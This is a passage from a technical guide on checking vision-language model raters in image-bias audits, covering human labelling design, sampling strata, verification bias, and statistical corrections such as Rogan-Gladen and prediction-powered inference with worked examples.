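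The drawback of blind labelling is that people overlook things, as the students who checked VisionValueBench may have done. An auditor can add a second pass in which the raters see the model's reasons and may revise their labels, as long as the auditor keeps the blind labels and calculates the main agreement rate from them.

At least two people should label each image. With only one, a disagreement between the model and the label could be a mistake by either the model or the person, and there is no way to compare the model's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. Park and colleagues had a single author label each image. That is defensible given the close agreement in the pilot, but it wouldn't be for a vaguer rubric. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, decisions based on one rating per item differed from those of the whole population of raters for 30% of items.

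### Choosing the rater model and checking it

Auditors often compare several models, or several versions of a rubric, and keep the one that agrees best with people. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues were more open about this than most. They drew 400 outputs for each of six measures (2,400 outputs, from nine generators in total) and ran four candidate models on all of them.

| Candidate | Kappa with people | Agreement | Largest error on the six measures |
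|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.81 | 90% | 5 points |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.72 | 86% | 15 points |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 0.62 | 81% | 15 points |
| LLaVA-Critic-R1 7B | 0.47 | 74% | 35 points |

The agreement rates are calculated from the published counts. The last column compares each candidate model's results for the sample, such as the share of correct layouts, with the results from the human labels. Qwen3-VL was a sensible choice because it was never far from the human labels, although it was the closest on only two of the six measures. The table also shows how much models of similar size vary, any of which an auditor might have picked without testing.

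The study then reported the winner's kappa of 0.81 on the same 2,400 outputs it had used to choose the winner. Such a figure is too high on average, because a candidate can win partly by happening to suit the sample. Here the effect must be tiny, since the kappa's sampling error is only about 0.02 and the runner-up was 0.09 behind, but it can be serious in a smaller study. Suppose an auditor tries ten wordings of a rubric on 100 images, and each wording's true rate of agreement with experts is 80%. If the wordings' errors are unrelated, the best of the ten will score about 86% by luck.

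Auditors should split the human labels into a tuning set and a test set. With 300 labelled images, an auditor might use 100 to choose the model and revise the rubric, then test the final version once on the other 200. Images from the same prompt should stay in the same set, because a near-copy of a tuning image is not a fair test.

### Which images should people check?

A simple random sample is the easiest to analyse, but it may contain few images of the kind that matters. Sampling separately from defined groups, or strata, avoids this. Three divisions are particularly useful in a bias audit:

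- **Bias type**, because a good average can hide a type on which the model does badly, as the results for religion did in the study by Dai and colleagues.
- **Generator**, because a model that misses more stereotypes in one generator's images will make that generator look better than it is. This is a differential error, and an overall agreement rate can't reveal it.
- **The model's own label**, because most images in many audits are unflagged, and a random sample would contain few flagged ones.

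Another option is to use the rater model's confidence to choose which items humans label. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) sorts items into equal-sized groups by confidence, estimates the error rates in each group, and can assign more human labels to the groups where the labels are least certain.

An auditor can't divide the sample by every variable at once. Five bias types, four generators and two model labels make 40 strata, so 300 images would leave seven or eight in each. Even the large sample that Zhang, Zhao and colleagues used contained only about 44 images per generator for each text-to-image measure, which gives a margin of error of about 9 points on an agreement rate of 90%. The sample should be largest for the groups that the audit's main claim is about. If that claim is a ranking of generators, the auditor needs enough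 images from each generator to estimate its error rates separately.

Whatever the design, the auditor has to record how many images each stratum contains and how many of them people checked. Without those numbers, nobody can calculate a result for the whole audit.

### A worked example

A rater model flags 600 of 10,000 images as stereotyped. Experts check 150 flagged and 150 unflagged images, each set chosen at random.

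| | Experts: stereotype | Experts: no stereotype | Checked | Total in audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 30 | 150 | 600 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 144 | 150 | 9,400 |

The experts checked a quarter of the flagged images but fewer than 2% of the unflagged ones, so the model's sensitivity in the sample, 95% (120 of 126 stereotyped images), is a large overestimate. Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. It arises when patients who screen positive are more likely to get the definitive test. According to *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate when there are few false negatives*, it inflates sensitivity and understates specificity.

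The correction is to apply the proportions from the checked images to the unchecked ones. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes this approach, the Begg and Greenes method, for screening tests. Each checked flagged image stands for 4 images, and each checked unflagged image for about 63:

- correctly flagged: 600 × 120/150 = 480
- wrongly flagged: 600 × 30/150 = 120
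- missed: 9,400 × 6/150 = 376
- correctly left unflagged: 9,400 × 144/150 = 9,024

Agreement is (480 + 9,024) / 10,000, or 95%, and specificity is 9,024 / 9,144, or 99%. But sensitivity is 480 / (480 + 376), or 56%, so the model missed nearly half of the stereotyped images. A rater that never flagged anything would still have agreed with the experts 91% of the time.

The 56% sensitivity estimate is very uncertain because it depends on six images in which the experts found missed stereotypes. Sensitivity would be 72% if they had found three and 46% if they had found nine. The approximate 95% confidence interval is 37% to 74%, and about 99% of the variance comes from the unflagged sample. The agreement rate is much more stable, at roughly 91–97%, but less useful.

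The sensitivity estimate would be most misleading if the experts had found no missed stereotypes in their sample of 150 unflagged images. The estimate would be 100%, but about 2% of all the unflagged images could still contain stereotypes, which would mean 188 missed stereotypes and a sensitivity of 72%.

More labels for unflagged images help, though slowly:

| Flagged images checked | Unflagged images checked | Approximate interval for sensitivity |
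|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150 | 37–74% |
| 50 | 250 | 41–70% |
| 150 | 600 | 46–66% |
| 150 | 1,000 | 48–64% |

These intervals assume that the experts keep finding stereotypes at the same rates. A simple random sample of 300 images would have given about the same interval as the equal split in the first row. But the equal split gives a more precise estimate of the share of flags that experts confirm. Its margin of error is about 6 points, compared with 18 points for the random sample, which would contain only about 18 flagged images. An auditor who mainly wants to know what the model misses should use most of the labels on unflagged images, especially those where a miss seems likely, such as images that a second rater model flagged.

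Human errors also have a large effect here. If an expert wrongly sees a stereotype in just 2% of the unflagged images, three of the six "missed" stereotypes aren't real, and the true sensitivity is about 72%. A second blind rater is therefore especially valuable for the unflagged images, even though nearly all of them will show no stereotype.

### What to report

A reader needs the following to judge a human check:

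- **The raters:** how many there were, how the team recruited, trained and paid them, whether they are authors, and any background relevant to the groups depicted that they agreed to share. "Expert" needs an explanation.
- **The task:** the full rubric and answer options, what the raters saw with each image, and whether they answered before seeing the model's label.
- **Human agreement:** the number of raters per image, their agreement on each question and bias type, the rule for combining their answers, and the reason for excluding anyone.
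- **The rater model:** its exact version and instructions, the alternatives the team tried, and whether the final check used new images.
- **The sample:** how the team drew it, with the number of images checked and the total number in each stratum.
- **The results:** all four counts of matching and conflicting labels for each question, before and after weighting, and the same counts for each generator if the audit compares generators.
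- **The uncertainty:** confidence intervals for sensitivity and specificity that take account of the sampling design.
- **The individual labels:** every rater's original answer, with identities removed, so that others can combine them differently.

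## How can a small set of expert labels correct a large set of model labels?

An auditor can use expert labels for some of the images to correct the result for all of them. Suppose a rater model flags 30% of 10,000 images as stereotyped, and experts label a random 300 of those images without seeing the model's answers.

| | Model: stereotype | Model: no stereotype | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: stereotype | 69 | 12 | 81 |
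| Experts: no stereotype | 24 | 195 | 219 |
| Total | 93 | 207 | 300 |

The experts flagged 27% of the 300 images and the model flagged 31%. They disagreed on 12%, and kappa is about 0.71. Many audits would report this kappa and then publish the model's rate of 30% for all 10,000 images. The margin of error on that rate is only 0.9 points, but it covers sampling error and leaves out the model's labelling errors. The experts' labels alone give 27%, plus or minus 5 points. There are two main ways to combine the two sets of labels.

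### Correcting with the model's error rates

The flagged images are a mixture of correct flags and false alarms:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for disease screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) developed it for rater models. In the example, sensitivity is 69/81, or 0.852, and specificity is 195/219, or 0.890. The corrected rate is about 25.7%.

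Raw rates tend to be too high when stereotypes are rare. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9 and 5% of images contain a stereotype, the model flags 14% of images, because it wrongly flags a tenth of the other 95%. When the flagged rate is lower than the false-alarm rate (1 − specificity), the correction formula gives a negative number. A result far below zero is a sign that the estimated error rates don't apply to these images.

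The corrected rate is uncertain because all three numbers in the formula are estimates. Lee and colleagues combine their uncertainties as follows:

variance = [f(1 − f)/N + (1 − t)² × sp(1 − sp)/m₀ + t² × se(1 − se)/m₁] / (se + sp − 1)²

Here f is the flagged rate among N images, t is the corrected rate, se and sp are the sensitivity and specificity, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of checked images with and without a stereotype. The margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the variance, or 5.1 points in the example. Running the model on a million more images would lower it only to 4.9 points, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the expert labels. For small samples, Lee and colleagues also add one correct and one incorrect answer to the counts behind each error rate. In their simulations with 200 human labels, the interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time. An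 interval around the raw rate almost never did, except where the two types of error canceled out.

A margin of error of 5.1 points is no narrower than the one from the experts' 300 labels alone. The correction uses those labels only to estimate how often the model errs, and discards their direct evidence that about 27% of the images are stereotyped.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction is more precise than an estimate from the same number of human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 0.85, even at the most favourable true rate of 50%. At 0.9, the correction helps only for true rates between 17% and 83%. If 8% of the images contained a stereotype, both would have to be about 0.94. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, none of the seven rater models they tested met the condition. GPT-4.1-mini met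 it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

### Prediction-powered inference

The second correction is simpler. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from the model's average over all the images and add the average difference between the experts and the model on the checked ones:

estimate = model's rate on all images + (experts' rate − model's rate on checked images)

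In the example this is 30% + (27% − 31%), or 26%. The method requires no assumptions about how the model produces its labels. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the variance, which for yes-or-no labels is

variance = f(1 − f)/N + (d − m²)/n

where n is the number of checked images, d is the share on which the experts and the model disagree, and m is the average difference between them. With d = 0.12 and m = −0.04, the margin of error is 4.0 points. Experts working alone would need about 475 labels to match it, so the model's 10,000 labels are worth only about 175 expert labels.

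*PPI++* (2023) adds a weight, λ, for the model's labels:

estimate = experts' rate + λ × (model's rate on all images − model's rate on checked images)

A weight of 0 gives the human-only estimate, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. The best weight depends on how closely the two sets of labels correspond, and is about 0.66 here. According to Chen and colleagues, when both sets of labels are yes-or-no, no other unbiased method can be more precise in large samples.

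| Method | Estimate | Margin of error | Equivalent expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's labels, uncorrected | 30% | ±0.9 (ignores labelling errors) | – |
| Experts' 300 labels only | 27% | ±5.0 | 300 |
| Correction from error rates | 25.7% | ±5.1 | about 290 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 26% | ±4.0 | about 475 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best weight | 26.3% | ±3.6 | about 590 |

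Prediction-powered inference also works for a 0–5 stereotype scale, with average scores in place of rates. Correcting from error rates is harder, because the auditor has to estimate how often the model gives each of the six grades to images of each true grade. Lee and colleagues simulated a six-grade scale with a rater that overused the middle grades. Of 1,000 items, 250 truly had the fourth grade. The rater gave that grade to 312 items on average, and the corrected count was 265. However, the corrected counts varied much more between simulations than the raw counts did.

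### How many expert labels can a model save?

The saving depends on ρ², the square of the correlation between the model's labels and the experts'. With N images in total and n expert labels, the corrected estimate is about as precise as one from this many expert labels:

effective labels = n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

In the example, ρ² is about 0.51, which gives the 590 in the table. Arawjo simulated this for a range of tests and recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6. At that level, each human label is worth about 1.5 human labels used alone. At a ρ² of 0.6, each is worth about 2.3. When ρ² is below 0.2, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.43, the gain is so small that Arawjo advises dropping the model's labels and analysing only the human ones.

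Arawjo's software package, evalstats, does not report corrected results when there are fewer than 15 human labels, and the paper advises at least 30 for each group being compared. These minimums are too low for rare stereotypes. If 8% of images contain a stereotype, a random sample of 15 has a 29% chance of containing none, and a sample of 30 contains an average of 2.4.

Experts and the model can also agree perfectly by luck when the sample is small. If they agree on all 30 checked images, prediction-powered inference assumes the model makes no errors, and the margin of error shrinks as if experts had labelled everything, even though the true disagreement rate could still be 10%. Arawjo suggests adding two made-up items to each group's labelled set, one false positive and one false negative, and disclosing them.

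Shen and colleagues propose another way to stabilise the estimate when labels are scarce. They estimate the true rate and the model's error rates together, but restrict the error rates to a plausible range calculated from the human labels. In the example, sensitivity would have to lie between roughly 80% and 89%, and specificity between 86% and 91%. This reduces random variation, but can introduce some bias if the true error rates lie outside the range. In their experiments, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all items alike. When they used separate error rates for items on which the model was more or less confident, the error fell by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative.

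### Comparing images before and after a fix

Suppose a developer tries to make a generator less stereotyped, and the flagged rate falls from 30% to 15%. Sensitivity and specificity were both 0.9 on the old images. The true improvement depends on the model's error rates on the new ones:

| Sensitivity on new images | Specificity on new images | True rate before | True rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
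| 0.9 | 0.9 | 25% | 6% |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 25% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 25% | 25% |

In the first row, the raw labels understate the improvement. When error rates are the same in both groups, the raw difference equals the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), so a true fall of 19 points looks like 15. In the other rows, the error is differential, meaning that error rates differ between the groups, and this can exaggerate the improvement or make one appear where there is none. Sensitivity could easily fall after a fix, because removing the most blatant stereotypes leaves the subtle ones, which are harder to detect.

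The safest approach is to have experts label a random sample from each group and correct each group separately. Suppose they label 300 old and 300 new images, and sensitivity has dropped to 0.6. Prediction-powered inference with the best weights then estimates the fall at 15 points, plus or minus 4.5, on average. Using the expert labels alone would give a margin of 6.0.

Most of this gain comes from the old images. On the new ones, ρ² is only 0.18, below Arawjo's lower threshold, and the best weight falls to about 0.34. Giving the model's labels full weight there would result in a margin of 4.1 points, compared with 3.4 from ignoring them.

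Detecting a small difference between generators takes many expert labels, even with a good rater model. Suppose two generators have each produced 10,000 images, about a quarter of them stereotyped, and the model's labels match the experts' as closely as in the first example. By Chen and colleagues' formulas, we would need about 170 expert labels per generator with the model, and 330 without it, for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-percentage-point difference. For a 3-point difference, we would need about 2,000 with the model and 3,500 without it.

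If the old and new images come from the same prompts, experts can label both images for each sampled prompt. How much the model's labels help then depends on how well their change from the old image to the new one matches the change in the experts' labels. A model can agree well with experts on each set of images and still detect the change poorly, or the other way round.

### Do error rates shift in practice?

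*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compared two ways of getting an image that matches its prompt from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The first was to generate 16 images and have a VLM pick the best. The second was to train the generator further by reinforcement learning, with an automatic check as the reward, and then generate a single image. People and a second VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B, judged one image from each method for 398 prompts.

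| | Picked from 16 | Trained generator |
|---|---|---|
| Correct according to people | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| Correct according to Qwen3-VL | 77.1% | 76.6% |
| Share of correct images that Qwen3-VL passed | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Share of wrong images that Qwen3-VL passed | 34.7% | 18.8% |

People preferred the trained generator by 5.5 points, while Qwen3-VL rated the two methods practically the same. Qwen3-VL passed the same share of correct images from both methods, but it passed nearly twice as large a share of the wrong images when the other VLM had picked them. Bhatnagar's explanation is that the other VLM had chosen each image from 16, so the wrong ones tended to have errors that VLMs overlook.

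Pooling the 796 images gives a sensitivity of 0.950 and a specificity of 0.724. Correcting both methods with these pooled rates gives shares of 73.5% for the picked images and 72.7% for the trained generator, which is still the wrong order. Using separate error rates for each method recovers the human result.

The same problem appeared with other models and in another sample. Idefics3-8B, a VLM from another family, passed 32% of the wrong picked images and 18% of the wrong images from the trained generator. For the larger Qwen3-VL-32B, the figures were 33% and 15%. In a second human check on newly drawn images, all three VLMs again passed wrong images much more often when they were picked images. Checking for a green laptop is simpler than checking for a stereotype, so there is little reason to expect more stable error rates in a bias audit.

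### Using one model to guide a fix and to score it

The picked images show what can go wrong when a rater model, or one like it, has already influenced which images exist. In the extreme case, a developer regenerates every image that a rater model flags until it passes. Suppose 25% of the generator's images are stereotyped, and the model's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9. If the same model then scores the final images, it flags none, although 3.6% still contain a stereotype. Its sensitivity on this set is zero, because only the stereotypes it misses are left. Correcting its result with the old error rates would give an estimated true rate of −12.5%.

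Training against an automatic score can have a similar effect. The reward for Bhatnagar's trained generator came from an object detector with a colour check. A detector-based judge passed 89.7% of the trained generator's correct images but only 78.9% of the correct images picked by a VLM. It reported a gap of 10.8 points between the two methods, about twice the gap people saw. The reward itself was even more uneven across the two methods. The detector judge and the VLM judge therefore each favoured the method that had used the same kind of model.

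In the audit by Barve and colleagues, GPT-4o rewrote the image prompts to reduce stereotypes and also scored the resulting images. This is less direct than having GPT-4o pick the images, because rewriting prompts doesn't select pictures it has already misjudged. But GPT-4o would probably remove the stereotypes it detects and leave the others, which it would also fail to flag when scoring. The published accuracy figures don't show whether GPT-4o's sensitivity fell.

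Even if a different model scores the fix, the auditor still needs expert labels for the images produced after it. Using a different model is a sensible precaution because some gains disappear under another rater, as the InternVL3 results showed, but the second model can be biased too. Idefics3 also rated Bhatnagar's images leniently, although it wasn't used to pick them and its language model came from a different family than the picker's. Similarly, replacing the colour classifier in the detector judge with one trained elsewhere removed only part of the judge's bias.

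### False findings at high agreement

A rater model can also make two groups appear different when they are really the same. Statistical tests normally produce such false positives about 5% of the time. Arawjo simulated tests on uncorrected model scores and found much higher rates, even when the model's scores agreed closely with people's. For yes-or-no labels, higher kappa reduced the risk, but the false-positive rate could still be about 37% at a kappa of 0.81. For scores on a 1–5 scale, the risk was highest when agreement on measures such as weighted kappa was between 0.80 and 0.90, which many researchers would call almost perfect. The risk returned to normal only when agreement was above 0.99.

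This is probably because random errors lower agreement but also hide bias, so the same bias is easier to mistake for a real difference when the rater is more consistent. Suppose two generators are equally stereotyped, with 500 images each, and a rater model scores one of them 0.2 points too high on average. The experts' scores have a standard deviation of 1. If the model's scores have a standard deviation of 1.8, they correlate at 0.56 with the experts' scores within each generator, and the false difference is not significant (p ≈ 0.08). If the model's standard deviation is 1.2, the correlation rises to 0.83 and the false difference becomes significant (p ≈ 0.008). Adding images makes this worse because it reduces the random error in the averages but not the bias.

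Arawjo demonstrates the problem with 860 essays on four topics by students learning English. The scenario is fictional, but the essays and scores are real. Six language models from different providers scored the essays, and the researcher in the scenario averaged their scores. On a random sample of 30 essays per topic, the average agreed with two trained raters at a weighted kappa of 0.66. The uncorrected scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), and three of the six pairwise comparisons were significant.

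The trained raters had scored all 860 essays, and their scores showed no significant difference between topics (p = 0.47). The models had scored essays on "Being busy" about 0.15 points too high and those on "Distance learning" 0.06 points too low. These errors are small on a five-point scale, but so were the apparent differences between topics, which were at most 0.2 points. After prediction-powered correction with the 120 human labels, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31). Across 300 random choices of which essays to label, the corrected overall test gave a false positive 5% of the time, which is the intended rate.

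The same kind of error can hide a real improvement. In another of Arawjo's demonstrations, with simulated scores, a rater gave higher scores to longer text. Its scores showed no benefit from a plainer writing style, even though its agreement with people was 0.83. The corrected estimate, based on 15 human labels per condition, showed a benefit of 1.4 points on a 25-point scale, close to the true 1.5.

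Arawjo concludes that researchers should correct model scores no matter how closely they agree with human labels. This is good advice for any comparison where a small difference matters.

### When the corrections fail

Prediction-powered inference assumes that the model's average error on the images experts checked matches its average error on all the images. If the checked images are a random sample, the two averages differ only by chance. If they come from another generator, the averages generally differ, even if the model's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both generators. In the example with both at 0.9, the model flagged 30% of the first generator's images when 25% were stereotyped, so the correction was −5 points. If the model flags 60% of a second generator's images, the true rate is 62.5%, and the correction should be +2.5 points. Reusing the first correction would give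 an estimate of 55%.

The correction from error rates still works when the base rate in the checked set differs from the rate to be estimated, because it depends only on sensitivity and specificity. Lee and colleagues simulated checked sets with base rates from 25% to 75% while the rate to be estimated stayed at 50%, and only this correction remained unbiased. It suits an auditor who has to reuse old expert labels or who deliberately adds stereotyped images to the checked set.

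The correction's weakness is that it assumes the model's error rates are the same on the expert-labeled images as on the images being audited. For example, an auditor could generate the extra images from prompts that explicitly ask for the stereotype, but these would probably show it more blatantly than ordinary images do. The estimated sensitivity would then be too high, and the corrected rate too low. The correction also becomes very unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because the formula divides by their sum minus 1, which is then close to zero.

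Both methods need adjusting if the experts checked a larger share of some types of image than of others. In the previous section's example, the model flagged 600 of 10,000 images, and experts checked 150 flagged and 150 unflagged ones. They found stereotypes in 42% of the checked images, while the model had flagged 50%. Subtracting this 8-point difference from the overall flagged rate of 6% would give −2%. Correcting the flagged and unflagged images separately, then weighting each group by its size, gives an estimated stereotype rate of 8.6%.

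The margins of error also assume that the checked images are independent. If the 300 images came from 30 prompts, with ten images each, and the model's errors on images from the same prompt had a correlation of 0.2, the margin of 4.0 points would grow to about 6.7. Checking one image from each of 300 prompts avoids this increase. Labels from the tuning set are also unsuitable for the correction.

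Both corrections treat the expert labels as the truth, so they can't remove a mistake that the experts and the model share. If one panel of experts would flag 20% of a set of images and another would flag 35%, the estimate would move towards the figure of whichever panel supplied the labels, and the margin of error would not include the difference between the panels.
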